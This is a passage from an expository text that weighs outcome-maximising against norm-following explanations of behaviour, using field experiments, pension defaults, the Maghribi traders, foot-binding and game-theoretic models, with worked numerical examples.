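Ekman and colleagues also applied the method of the taxi studies to sales from before the experiment. They found a large negative elasticity, as income targets would produce, but most of it came from the division problem. Sellers tended to work more the day after a good day. Other experiments have had mixed results. Swiss bicycle messengers worked more when their pay rose but put in less effort per hour, and the hours of Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers depended on how much cash they needed that day. It is sensible for a driver who has to pay a school fee by the evening to work towards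 a fixed sum.

### Trading experience

With experience, drivers seem to respond better to pay, and traders may become less attached to what they own. Experimenters can test for this attachment by randomly giving half of a group mugs and the other half chocolate bars, then letting anyone swap. If people simply choose the item they prefer, the same share of each half should end up with a mug. In practice, people keep what they were given more often than this predicts. Economists call this the endowment effect, and according to prospect theory, it happens because giving up the mug feels like a loss.

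List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied two marketplaces and found that the endowment effect, in which people demand more to part with a good than they would pay for it, faded as trading experience increased. This pattern could also arise if people who dislike parting with things might never become traders, so he tested whether experience itself mattered and concluded that it played a significant role. In a 2011 paper with the same main title, List gave people market experience in a field experiment instead of relying on those who had sought it out. He found that experience alone could eliminate the effect.

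An outcome-maximising account predicts this if people learn that keeping an item they like less is a mistake. But a norm could have a similar effect. Someone may keep the mug because handing back a gift seems rude, then find out at a trade fair that nobody minds an offer to swap. That person would have learned from experience which rule applies. Experience doesn't remove every inconsistency. Professional sports card dealers have violated dominance in some tests, and the Chicago traders still gave some inconsistent answers to the Allais problem.

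### Money pumps and the weekly shop

Most of us get plenty of practice at buying food. The money-pump argument for transitivity can be turned into a measure of how consistently we do it. Suppose a shopper has £5 a week for a hot drink, and buys one packet each week at these prices:

| Week | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5 | £4 | £6 | Coffee |
| 2 | £6 | £5 | £4 | Tea |
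| 3 | £4 | £6 | £5 | Cocoa |

In the first week she bought coffee although tea was cheaper, so she seems to prefer coffee to tea. By the same reasoning, she prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. A trader who knew this could buy tea for £4 in the first week and sell it to her for £5 in the second. He could then buy cocoa for £4 and sell it to her for £5 in the third week, and buy coffee for £4 to sell to her when the first week's prices returned. He would make £3 for every £15 she spent, or 20%.

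*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses records of American households' food purchases to calculate how much a trader could extract from the households in this way. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), most households were inconsistent, but the amounts they could have lost were small. Echenique, Lee and Shum also used the index in a statistical test that allowed for errors in the data, and could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

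If households maximised a fixed utility function and the records were perfect, there would be no violations. The violations are many but small, which suggests that households are close to consistent. However, the amount a trader can extract also depends on how much prices vary. If the cheaper drink each week had cost £4.90 instead of £4, the trader would have made only 30p from the same £15, although the shopper's preferences would have been just as circular. She might also have had a good reason for her choices, such as wanting a change or still having some coffee in the cupboard.

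Low losses don't count against the social account, since a family that bought the same basket every week out of custom would never make inconsistent choices. Checking whether a family buys less of something when its price goes up could show whether it follows custom or compares prices.

### Automatic pension saving

Saving for a pension involves much more money than buying a packet of tea, and people make the decision far less often. In an American 401(k) plan, employees pay part of their salary into a retirement account, and the employer often adds a contribution. Under automatic enrolment, new employees join unless they opt out. Some plans also raise the employee's contribution each year by default (auto-escalation).

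Suppose someone earns $60,000, and her employer adds 50 cents for each dollar she puts into its savings plan, up to 6% of her salary. If she saves $3,600 a year, she gets another $1,800, and joining takes one form. If she compares the results, she should join if she wants to save and stay out if she needs all of her salary now, whether or not the plan enrols her automatically. So the default should make little difference to someone who knows what she wants. It could matter more to someone who is unsure and treats it as advice. Someone who follows social norms might take it as a sign of what responsible employees do, and anyone who puts off paperwork would also stay with it.

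Early research estimated that automatic enrolment in 401(k) plans raised saving by 2.2% of income, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine plans over a longer period and estimated a lasting increase of 0.6% of income. For someone earning $60,000, that is $360 a year instead of $1,320. Auto-escalation added another 0.3%.

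Automatic enrolment and escalation raise savings by less than early estimates suggested because people don't stay where the default puts them. Many employees change jobs, often before they are entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions, and many then withdraw much of their savings. Only 40% of employees with an auto-escalation default let their contribution rise on the first scheduled date, and more opted out later. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* describes firms that introduced enrolment and escalation together. Employees hired after the change initially seemed to save an extra 3.5% of income compared with those hired before it, but the gap fell to 0.8% of income once Choi and colleagues took account of this behaviour.

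Defaults therefore affect people's savings, but less than data from soon after they join would suggest. People who opt out or cash in their savings have made a decision, though it may be a bad one. It is harder to tell why the others stay. A firm could test this by telling them that it had picked the default contribution at random. Those who had taken the default as advice, or as the proper thing for an employee to do, would then have a reason to reconsider, while those who were merely putting off the paperwork would probably keep it.

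### When the neighbours can see

Defaults work even when no one is watching, but other attempts to change behaviour rely on what neighbours do or might think. Voting is a good test of these because one person's vote almost never decides an election. If a voter would gain $10,000 from her candidate's victory and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, her expected gain is one cent. If she also cares about other people, and thinks a million of them would each gain $100, their total expected gain from her vote is $100. So an unselfish person who cares only about outcomes may have a reason to vote.

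Suppose a campaigner writes to a voter before polling day, promising to tell her neighbours whether she voted. The letter doesn't change what her vote can achieve, so it shouldn't affect whether she votes if she cares only about who wins. If she cares about her reputation or thinks her neighbours regard voting as a duty, it should make her more likely to vote. To separate these two motives, the campaigner could send other people a reminder that voting is a duty, without threatening to tell anyone whether they voted. This would remove the public exposure, like letting Asch's subjects write their answers down.

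The effect of comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours' is harder to interpret, because the comparison also provides information. A family that uses twice as much as similar homes may suspect that its boiler is faulty and that replacing it would save money, or it may simply be embarrassed. Families that use less than their neighbours could help to distinguish these motives. Learning this gives them no reason to use more if they want a low bill, but they may use more if they want to match their neighbours. If they were also told that others approve of low use, which would create a normative expectation, some of them might keep their use down.

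Even carefully run trials of such a letter can overstate its effect if only the favourable results are published. Suppose the letter raises turnout by one percentage point, and many towns run trials whose estimates vary around that figure with a standard error of two points. If journals publish only positive, statistically significant results, an estimate must exceed about 3.9 points to be published. Only about seven trials in 100 will qualify, and their estimates will average about 4.8 points. A government that relied on them and sent the letter to everyone would get about a fifth of the effect it expected. To avoid this, it would need the results of every trial, published or not.

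### When a fine looks like a price

A penalty can also fail because it changes which rule people think applies. Suppose a day-care centre closes at four, and a teacher has to wait with any child whose parent is late. One father would pay $8 for an extra half-hour at work, but he would pay $10 to avoid feeling bad about keeping the teacher waiting, so he comes on time.

The centre then introduces a $3 fine. If the father still feels as bad as before about being late, lateness now costs him the equivalent of $13, so he has even more reason to be punctual. But he may decide that the centre is now selling an extra half-hour of care for $3. If he therefore feels no guilt, he will be late, because the half-hour is worth $8 to him. A $15 fine would make him punctual in either case.

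If parents care only about money and time, any fine for lateness should make them more punctual. If they follow norms, a small fine could have the opposite effect, because they may start to see lateness as something they can pay for rather than a breach of their duty to the teacher. We could describe a parent as maximising utility both before and after the fine, but only by assuming that the fine removes the parent's guilt. The small fine may make lateness feel less like bad manners, whereas more money in the lost-wallet experiment seemed to make dishonesty feel worse.

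The centre could test the explanation by abolishing the fine. If parents had been late because they thought $3 was a good price, and they went back to thinking of lateness as rude, they should start arriving on time again. If they had come to see late collection as an ordinary service, they might be late even more often once it was free. The centre could also keep the $3 charge but tell parents that it was meant to discourage lateness and that paying it did not make lateness acceptable. A parent who cared only about the money would behave the same with or without that statement.

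## Historical evidence on custom and calculation

Historical records cover choices that no experimenter could set up. For centuries, Chinese parents decided whether to bind their daughters' feet, and medieval merchants entrusted goods to agents across the Mediterranean. Historians can also use records to trace a custom from its spread to its end, while a laboratory session lasts an hour or two.

This evidence is limited because historians have to infer people's motives. If villagers farmed the same way for 300 years, each generation may have obeyed custom, or each may have faced the same costs and reached the same decision. Historians on opposing sides of a dispute often agree on most of the facts but disagree about why people acted as they did.

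### Farm workers who did less for higher pay

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), Max Weber describes a farm worker who earned 1 mark an acre for mowing. He mowed 2½ acres a day and earned 2½ marks. When his employer raised the rate to 1¼ marks an acre, he could easily have mowed 3 acres and earned 3¾ marks. Instead he mowed 2 acres and earned the same 2½ marks.

Weber says that employers who raised piece rates found surprisingly often that their workers did less work. He calls the workers' attitude traditionalism. The worker asks how much he must do to earn his usual wage, which covers his usual needs, not how much he could earn by working as hard as possible. A taxi driver with a fixed daily target would behave the same way.

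Businessmen could be traditional too. Weber wrote that until about the middle of the nineteenth century, many textile merchants worked five or six hours a day, paid customary prices to the peasants who brought them cloth, and spent a good deal of time at the tavern. Then a young man from one of these families might start choosing his weavers carefully, supervising them closely and visiting customers in person. His competitors had to copy him or close. After a few years, only businesses that pursued profit would remain. Competition can therefore make the owners in a trade look like natural calculators, even if some of them changed their ways only because others had failed.

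Weber offers little evidence for the mower. He does not give the man's name, farm or date, and he does not count the workers who responded to higher rates as the mower did. His evidence about other workers comes largely from complaints by employers, who had an interest in blaming low output on their workers' character. Economic historians at the time also tended to believe that labourers before the modern age were naturally lazy, so few of them would have challenged the story.

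Kersting, Wohnsiedler and Wolf add in *Weber Revisited* that readers need to take Weber's nationalism into account. In the same chapter, Weber writes that Poles mow less the further east they come from, though he is arguing there that low pay and poor food make people work badly. In *History and theory in Max Weber's 'Protestant Ethic'*, Ghosh defends the book against the common charge that it is bad history, arguing that critics have misunderstood what kind of history Weber was writing. This defence concerns the book as a whole and doesn't establish how many mowers there were.

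Even if the story is true, the worker may have been weighing results. Mowing is exhausting, and if the village shop sold little that he wanted, an extra mark might have been worth less to him than a free afternoon. He may also have worried that if he mowed three acres at the new rate, his employer would see that he could have done so all along and might cut the rate the next year. To distinguish calculation from custom, an employer could have promised to keep the higher rate for ten years, or brought new goods to the shop. Either change should have led a calculating worker to mow more, but a worker attached to his customary wage might have carried on as before.

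### Peasants and the right to a living

A similar dispute concerns peasants' dealings with landlords and grain merchants. The historian E. P. Thompson and the political scientist James Scott are most associated with the idea of a "moral economy", in which poor people believe they have a right to a living and that the rich have a duty to respect it. The political scientist Samuel Popkin argued instead that peasants calculate what is best for themselves and their families. Thompson wrote about food riots in eighteenth-century England, and Scott and Popkin about villages in Southeast Asia.

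Suppose a family needs 100 baskets of rice a year to survive. Its land yields 240 baskets in a good year and 120 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The family can choose between two landlords:

| | Rent in a good year | Rent in a bad year | Family keeps | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First landlord | 60 | 60 | 180 or 60 | 120 |
| Second landlord | 130 | 10 | 110 every year | 110 |

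The family will probably choose the second landlord, although he takes more on average, because under the first it would go hungry in every bad year. On the moral-economy account, he is the better landlord because he respects the family's right to eat. But the choice also maximises expected utility for anyone who minds starving much more than they enjoy a surplus. So a preference for safety doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

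They differ more over what happens when the second landlord starts demanding a fixed rent. The moral-economy account predicts anger at a broken obligation, and perhaps revolt. The calculating peasant may be just as angry but has a reason not to join a revolt. Like a single vote, one family's support is very unlikely to decide the outcome, so joining would mean risking prison for almost no expected gain. On this account, leaders who want followers must offer something that only followers get, such as protection or a share of seized land.

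This helps to explain why villages with serious and widely shared grievances often do nothing about them. It is less good at explaining why English crowds sometimes seized a merchant's grain, sold it at what they considered a fair price, and gave him the money. People who only wanted cheap food would have done better to pay him nothing. The rioters may have hoped paying would save them from being hanged as thieves, but that would have worked only if the magistrates also thought a fair price made some difference.

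Both accounts can also be true of the same village. A rule that neighbours must help a family whose crop has failed works as insurance for everyone. A family may follow the rule out of duty for years and start to calculate only when it becomes rich enough not to need the insurance.

### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Cairo could avoid a long voyage by having an agent in Sicily sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that the traders solved this problem by forming a "coalition" based on reputation, in which no member would hire an agent who had cheated another member.

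Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains that merchants who had lost nothing to a cheat would still protect themselves by refusing to hire him, however capable he was. Even if he was no more dishonest by nature than anyone else, they would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Suppose an agent could steal 60 dinars. A merchant must then pay him enough above his other possible earnings that losing the work would cost him at least 60. An agent with a good name can expect ten more voyages, some for this merchant and some for others, so an extra 6 dinars a voyage is enough. A known cheat can expect only the four voyages this merchant needs, because nobody else will hire him afterwards, so he would need an extra 15 dinars a voyage.

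So the cheat is more expensive to hire, and each merchant avoids him without anyone having to enforce the boycott. But this works only because the merchants expect one another to avoid cheats. If they didn't, an agent who stole from one merchant could soon find work with another. Every agent would then need the extra 15 whatever his record, and merchants would have no reason to avoid a cheat. According to Greif, the Maghribi traders expected one another to avoid cheats, while merchants in Genoa relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with his agents.

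In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reply that the coalition never existed. They say the traders used both Jewish courts and Muslim judges, and often set up formal partnerships. In one kind of case, the Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie also say none of Greif's examples shows a boycott by the whole group.

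Both sides rely on the same papers, which traders left in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo because Jews did not throw away writing that might contain the name of God. Greif (2012) goes through five disputed cases. These are three of them, with the critics' readings as he reports them:

| Case | Greif's reading | Edwards and Ogilvie's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Abūn ben Sadaqa, whom others accused of embezzlement | Traders were ashamed to receive his letters, and he struggled to find partners | He faced an accusation in court, and the damage to his name only added to the legal penalty |
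| Khallūf ben Mūsā, who sold another trader's pepper cheaply and his own for more, then shared the gain | He was protecting his name among all the traders | He wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership without trouble |
| Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, whom a merchant accused of keeping money from a sale | People who owed him money held it back because of the accusation | They held back money owed to his father's estate, after a legal document arrived about another matter |

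Some of the disagreement is about translation. Greif says that the word translated as "court" in Abūn's letter is *majlis*, which can mean any hall where people gathered, and that no judge was involved. In Khallūf's case, he points out that the lawsuit his critics mention came 12 years after the pepper sale and was about something else.

Yaḥyā's case shows how hard it is to separate the two methods. His accuser appealed to a court several times without success, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. The accuser seems to have thought that publicity would hurt Yaḥyā more than legal action would.

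Greif has never denied that the traders used courts, but he and his critics disagree about whether fear of the courts kept distant agents honest. He notes that a standard collection of 818 documents includes only 26 from courts, and that the sources his critics cite describe just four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to count in this way. Their worry is reasonable, since we wouldn't expect a synagogue to store the records of Muslim judges. An effective threat, whether of boycott or of prison, also leaves few traces because it rarely has to be carried out.

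The evidence seems strong enough to reject the claim that there are no examples of reputation at work, but it doesn't show that reputation could have worked without courts. *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)* takes a similar view, describing the traders as a looser network than Greif's model suggests but accepting that reputation was central.

On either reading, the traders were weighing consequences. In Greif's model, each merchant keeps to the boycott because hiring a cheat would cost him more, although from outside the boycott looks like a custom. The traders' motives are less clear from their letters. One agent explained that he had acted to keep anyone from saying he had disobeyed his orders. He may have feared losing business or thought that a good agent obeys orders.

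### Foot-binding as a convention

Chinese mothers began to bind their daughters' feet when the girls were about six to eight. They bent the four smaller toes under the foot and kept it tightly wrapped for years, to produce a pointed foot about four inches long. The binding was extremely painful and sometimes fatal, and it left many women barely able to walk. The custom lasted roughly a thousand years, despite the government's attempts to ban it in 1665 and 1847, and then disappeared from most places within a generation.

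In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) explains why foot-binding lasted so long and ended so suddenly by treating it as a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Parents bound their daughters' feet because men would not marry women with natural feet. Most families might have preferred to give up the custom together, but a family that gave it up alone would have had an unmarriageable daughter. Mackie notes that some families practised foot-binding even though they opposed it.

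His model is a diagram, which we can fill in with invented numbers. Imagine a family whose daughters and sons will marry into 100 other families. The value of each choice depends on how many of the others leave their daughters' feet alone:

| Other families that do not bind | Value of binding | Value of not binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 |
| 30 | 12 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 70 |

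If everyone else binds, the family should bind too, because 0 is better than −30. If nobody else does, it should not, because 70 is better than 40. Both situations are stable, although everyone is better off in the second.

The tipping point is 50. Below it, each family does better by binding, so any small group that stops will tend to start again. Once the number stopping passes that point, families do better by stopping, and each one that stops makes the choice easier for the next. The model therefore predicts that the custom can survive centuries of private doubt and then collapse within a few years.

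To reach the tipping point, reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Missionaries started the first in 1874, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In the table, a group of 30 families that stops together does as well as it did when everyone was binding, and a larger group does better.

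On these numbers, members of a group this large are still tempted to break their promise, contrary to Mackie's claim, because a member who goes back to binding gets 12 instead of 0. The promise therefore has to be public, so that breaking it would disgrace the family.

The societies also taught people about the harm that binding did and told them that the rest of the world did not practise it. Suppose this raises the value of not binding by 12 and lowers the value of binding by 6. The tipping point then falls from 50 to 20. The 30 families that have already promised now exceed it, so everyone else follows.

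Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls reaching the age for binding, since binding could not be undone in older women. Other family customs changed much more slowly. Parents still arranged 31% of urban marriages in 1946–1949, long after foot-binding had ended in the cities. Mackie takes this as evidence that the societies, not general modernisation, ended the custom.

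His account of how foot-binding began is more speculative. He suggests that emperors wanted to stop their many wives and concubines from meeting other men, and that lower-ranking families copied the palace to help their daughters marry upwards. But the model of how the custom survived and ended doesn't depend on this, since it would work the same way if foot-binding had begun as a fashion among dancers.

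### Foot-binding and girls' work

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates think most writers have overlooked the work that girls did. Their book *Bound Feet, Young Hands* begins with a woman from Shaanxi province whose mother bound her feet when she was seven. Her mother told her that nobody would want to marry a girl with big feet, and once they got home, she made the girl sit and spin thread. Neighbours brought cotton for her to spin and paid her in money or steamed bread.

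Bossen and Gates argue from interviews with about 1,800 elderly women that foot-binding was a way of making young girls sit still and work with their hands, at a time when many families depended on selling what they made. Bossen says in CNN (2017) that the custom died out when factory-made cloth and imports destroyed the value of this work. According to *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, girls who did handwork for income were significantly more likely to have bound feet, and foot-binding declined earlier where girls did not do such work.

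This result fits the theory, but it could also arise if foot-binding led to handwork. A girl who could hardly walk could do little work in the fields, so her mother may have set her to spinning instead. It is also unclear why parents would need to break a girl's feet to keep her spinning, when parents elsewhere did so by threatening her or shutting her indoors.

Mackie's explanation has difficulties in the villages too. Gates found that hardly any of the women she interviewed remembered hearing propaganda against foot-binding. Mackie replies that the societies could have influenced villages through the example of richer families. He also thinks the two explanations are compatible.

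Two economic studies of foot-binding support a combination of custom and calculation. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, argue that the practice spread when men gained more chances to rise in society, which gave women more reason to compete for the most successful husbands. Their archival data suggest that it was less common where families would have lost more by giving up women's labour. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, found that women in early twentieth-century Taiwan were more likely to unbind their feet where sugarcane farming, which was growing rapidly and creating work for women, had expanded.

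Districts where women were already unbinding their feet might have taken up cane farming sooner, so Cheng and colleagues used the routes of railways built only to carry cane. The railways encouraged cane farming, and if they affected foot-binding in no other way, any difference in foot-binding along their routes must have come from cane farming. This is better evidence of cause than comparing girls who spun with girls who did not.

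The sudden end of footbinding is consistent with both explanations. In the table above, a new job for women with natural feet would raise the value of not binding, just as the reformers' campaign did. A gradual rise in women's wages could therefore have no visible effect for years, then push a district past its tipping point. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know whether families in the same village stopped at different times, depending on their daughters' work, or all at once, when potential husbands changed their minds.

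In both explanations, parents had practical reasons for foot-binding. A mother could also have done it only because her own mother had, and she might have told a traveller who asked that it was the custom. But if most mothers had done it for that reason alone, sugarcane should have made little difference to the practice.

### Long-run effects and their statistics

Some economists look for traces of old ways of life in people's attitudes today. One idea is that farming with ploughs shaped beliefs about women's roles. Ploughing takes more strength than hoeing, so where people used ploughs, men tended to work in the fields and women at home. The belief that women belong at home may have persisted after people stopped farming. Another idea is that the medieval Church's bans on marriage between relatives weakened extended families in Europe, so people had to deal with strangers more and became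 more individualistic.

A third idea is that people should be less attached to tradition if their ancestors lived in an unstable climate. Suppose farmers who experiment find the best crop 70% of the time. If the climate hardly changes, their grandparents' crop might still be the best 90% of the time, so they should copy their grandparents. If the climate changes a lot, that crop might be the best only 50% of the time, so they should experiment. On this account, respect for custom is itself a sensible response to circumstances, at least for the generations that formed it.

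Researchers test such ideas by comparing what people do or say now in places with different histories. The main statistical problem is that neighbouring places resemble one another in almost everything. Suppose we find a correlation of 0.4 between ancient farming methods and modern attitudes across 60 countries. If the countries were independent, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero only about 0.2% of the time. But if they fell into six regions of ten near-identical countries, we would have only six independent cases, and chance would produce such a correlation more than 40% of the time.

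Researchers can check for this by generating random maps in which neighbouring places are similar. If 200 of 1,000 such maps predict modern attitudes as well as the map of ploughs does, we shouldn't put much trust in the plough as an explanation. Researchers can also compare places only within the same region, but this may hide a real effect. If ploughs spread across whole regions and changed attitudes there, most of the evidence will lie in the differences between regions.

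Historical evidence can also be misleading because causes overlap. Weber's larger claim was that Protestantism encouraged the hard work and thrift that modern capitalism needed. Kersting and colleagues examined counties in Prussia after 1870 and found that Protestantism made no difference to savings, incomes or literacy. Ethnic differences were large, and the researchers think discrimination was the likely reason. Since many Prussian Catholics were Poles, someone who looked only at religion could have mistaken the effects of discrimination for those of a Protestant work ethic.

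Studying the children of immigrants avoids some of these problems. If women who grew up in the same city under the same laws are more or less likely to have jobs depending on how their grandparents farmed, their families have probably passed something on. But families pass on money, education and contacts as well as customs, and emigrants may not be typical of the place they leave.

Even a convincing link across 500 years would not show that people follow custom without thinking about results. In the model of foot-binding, an old custom lasts because, in each generation, anyone who dropped it alone would be worse off. A woman today might stay at home because her family taught her that she should, or because local employers expect her to and offer her no good jobs. We could find out which by seeing what she does when a good job becomes available.

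### When people learn what others think

People sometimes keep a custom because they misjudge one another's opinions. In a hypothetical town, husbands decide whether their wives may take jobs. Privately, 80% of men think women should be free to work, but each believes only 40% do, because nobody talks about it. A second wage is worth 10 to a husband, who loses 20 if everyone disapproves and proportionately less if fewer do. He thinks 60% disapprove, so he expects a loss of 12 and his wife stays at home. If he learns that only 20% disapprove, the expected loss falls to 4 and he agrees to her working.

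A researcher could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the husbands the true figure and then offering all of them help finding work for their wives. If more of the informed husbands accepted, their mistake about others must have helped keep the custom going.

This would not prove that the husbands had been calculating all along. Some may have wanted their wives to work but feared gossip, which is consequentialist reasoning from a false belief. Others may have thought that a decent husband respects his community's standards, and changed their minds when they learned that those standards were not what they had supposed. These men would have been following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because their preference depended on what they thought others approved of. Others may have taken their neighbours' opinion as evidence that jobs were safe for women, which is copying for information.

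To separate the first two groups, the researcher could offer some husbands paid work for their wives before revealing the true figure. The wives could do this work without any neighbour finding out. Men who fear only gossip should accept it. Men who think the rule deserves respect may refuse, then let their wives take an ordinary job once they hear that most of the town no longer believes in it.

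Learning what others think may not be enough if people also need others to act. Mackie describes a 1980 survey of 110 university students in Somalia, where female genital cutting was nearly universal. About 60% of both women and men thought the practice should end, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. A father who learns that most other fathers dislike the practice must still worry whether their sons will marry his daughter if she is uncut. He needs to know what they will do, which a private survey can't show. Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal had recognised this without having heard of his article, and had begun to make public promises to stop, much as the Chinese societies had done a century earlier.

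## Attempts to explain norm-following as maximising, and maximising as a norm

The husbands in the hypothetical town weighed their neighbours' disapproval against a second wage. Economists often explain norms this way, as one more thing people take into account when they maximise utility. If they are right, the social account describes a special case of maximising. Others have recently argued the reverse, that weighing up outcomes is itself a custom, which people learn from their culture and follow where it seems appropriate.

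### Adding a norm to the utility function

The simplest way to explain norm-following as maximising is to give the utility function a term for it. Capraro and colleagues describe a model by the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber in which every action has a score for how socially appropriate people think it is. We can write a person's utility as

payoff + φ × appropriateness,

where φ is how much that person cares about doing what others approve of.

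In the traffic-light task, people who went early ended up with about 85 cents and people who waited with about 35. Suppose that appropriateness runs from −1 to 1, and that people give waiting a score of 0.9 and going early a score of −0.7. With φ in cents, the two choices are worth:

Waiting: 35 + 0.9φ

Going early: 85 − 0.7φ

Waiting is better if 1.6φ is more than 50, so a person waits if φ is above 31.25 cents. Someone with a φ of 40 gets 71 from waiting and 57 from going early. Someone with a φ of 20 gets 53 from waiting and 71 from going early, so they jump the light.

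A single choice can't test the model, but economists have used a rule-following task to estimate each person's φ. They can then use the estimate to predict that person's other decisions. If most people think an equal split is appropriate in the dictator game, the model predicts that those who waited at the light in the rule-following task will give more than those who didn't.

The model also predicts how people respond to a change in cost. A 10% chance of losing everything cuts the average gain from going early to 41.5 cents, which lowers the threshold to about 26. Only people with a φ between 26 and 31 should switch to waiting, which may be why this risk made little difference. When the chance of punishment was 90%, even someone with a φ of zero should have waited, so the model doesn't explain the 22% who still went early, unless they enjoyed the gamble.

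The model doesn't supply the appropriateness scores, so researchers have to ask people for them. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) argues that they often ask for the wrong thing, because people's unselfish behaviour in one-off, anonymous dealings with strangers often follows their own view of what is right, which may differ from what others approve of. This fits the die-roll experiments, where changing subjects' beliefs about other people's reports didn't change their own reports. But researchers would then need a score from each person before the choice, because someone who has just jumped the light may play down the rule.

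Fixed scores also can't explain people who wait only if enough others do. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) gives each norm an intrinsic value, a social value that rises with the share of others who follow it, and a random element. Suppose waiting has an intrinsic value of 20 cents to someone and a social value of 60 cents if everyone else waits. If a share p of the others wait, following the rule is worth 20 + 60p cents to her. This exceeds the 50 cents she gives up by waiting if more than half of the others wait. The model also allows two norms to be worth more together than separately, in which case a campaign against one might weaken the other.

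### Norms as equilibria

Another approach does without a norm term. In a 1969 book, the philosopher David Lewis explained conventions as solutions to problems in which each person wants to do what the others do. Suppose two traders can do business only if they both weigh their goods in pounds or both use kilos:

| | He uses pounds | He uses kilos |
|---|---|---|
| She uses pounds | 2 each | 0 each |
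| She uses kilos | 0 each | 3 each |

Each trader does best to use the same unit as the other, whether pounds or kilos. Both arrangements are equilibria, meaning that neither trader can gain by changing alone. The model predicts that traders who start with pounds will keep them, although both would prefer kilos, but it doesn't predict which unit they start with.

The economist Peyton Young showed how a population might move between conventions. Suppose each trader remembers a few recent deals, expects the next one to be similar, and occasionally experiments. A trader who expects a share p of the others to use kilos has an expected payoff of 3p from kilos and 2(1 − p) from pounds, so she switches to kilos once p is above 40%. In a town that already uses kilos, more than 60% of the deals she remembers would have to be in pounds before she switched back. A chance run of experiments is therefore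 more likely to end the use of pounds than of kilos, and over a very long period the town should mostly use kilos. If both measures gave the same payoff, neither would be more likely than the other in the model.

Gintis and Helbing (2015), in *Homo Socialis*, model norms as correlated equilibria, in which people coordinate using a shared signal. For example, suppose two drivers arrive at a crossing. Going while the other waits is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10. A traffic light shows green to one and red to the other. The driver with the red light expects the other to go, so she prefers to wait. The driver with the green light expects her to wait, so he goes. Both obey the light without the threat of punishment, and a rule such as giving way to the right would work the same way.

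Anderson accepts that conventions explain which side of the road people drive on, but thinks they explain few other norms, because people can often gain by breaking a norm while others keep it. Repeated dealings can remove the temptation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, suppose there is always a 50% chance of another round, and one player copies whatever the other did last. If the other player starts defecting and never stops, she gets 4 instead of 3 now, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. On average there will be one later round, so she does better to cooperate.

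This can't explain why strangers cooperate when they will never meet again. Companies can make one-off meetings more like a repeated game, as when a traveller trusts a Burger King in a new town because of her experience in another. But Anderson points out that someone first had to persuade the separate restaurants to act as one company, which was already a problem of cooperation.

The threat of punishment doesn't solve the problem either, because someone must be willing to punish. If people punish only because they fear being punished themselves, someone must punish those who fail to punish, and so on without end. Anderson adds that we rarely punish people for failing to punish, and that among Swiss taxpayers, neither the chance of detection nor the size of the penalty predicts how much tax people evade. The regress is a serious problem for models that assume everyone is selfish, but less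 so for Krupka and Weber's, since a person with a high φ might punish others because it is the proper thing to do.

### Identities that are costly to betray

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton add people's sense of who they are to the utility function. In their model, people place themselves and others in social categories, each with norms for how its members should behave, and they lose utility when they break the norms of their own category.

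Suppose a man could earn 30 more as a nurse than in a warehouse, but he thinks of nursing as women's work, and doing it would bother him as much as losing 40 in pay. He stays in the warehouse, while a woman with the same two offers becomes a nurse. If he stops thinking of nursing as women's work, he should take the nursing job even though the pay hasn't changed. The model also predicts that some men will resent a male nurse even though he doesn't cost them any money, because his choice blurs a category they belong to.

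Researchers have to find out which social categories people use, what each category requires of them, and how much it hurts to break those requirements. They must also predict which identity will matter in a given situation, for example whether a doctor at a dinner party will feel like a physician or a guest.

### Whether people follow norms for the sake of an outcome

The philosopher Jon Elster objected that norms are not oriented to outcomes. Rational instructions take the form "do X if you want to achieve Y", whereas the simplest norms take the form "do X". A person who waits at a red light because that is the rule isn't trying to achieve anything by waiting.

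The sociologist Opp, in *Norms and Rationality*, replies that Elster overlooks psychological outcomes. Someone who has internalised a norm will have a bad conscience if she breaks it and a good one if she keeps it. Opp also argues that people who follow norms without thinking may still be maximising. For example, a man who moves to a new flat compares ways of getting to work, then takes the underground every day without thinking until the costs or benefits change.

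The example of the underground suits habits better than norms, because most people learned norms such as table manners as children and never compared them with the alternatives. Opp answers that parents taught these norms with rewards and punishments. But this explains how someone acquired a norm, not why she follows it now.

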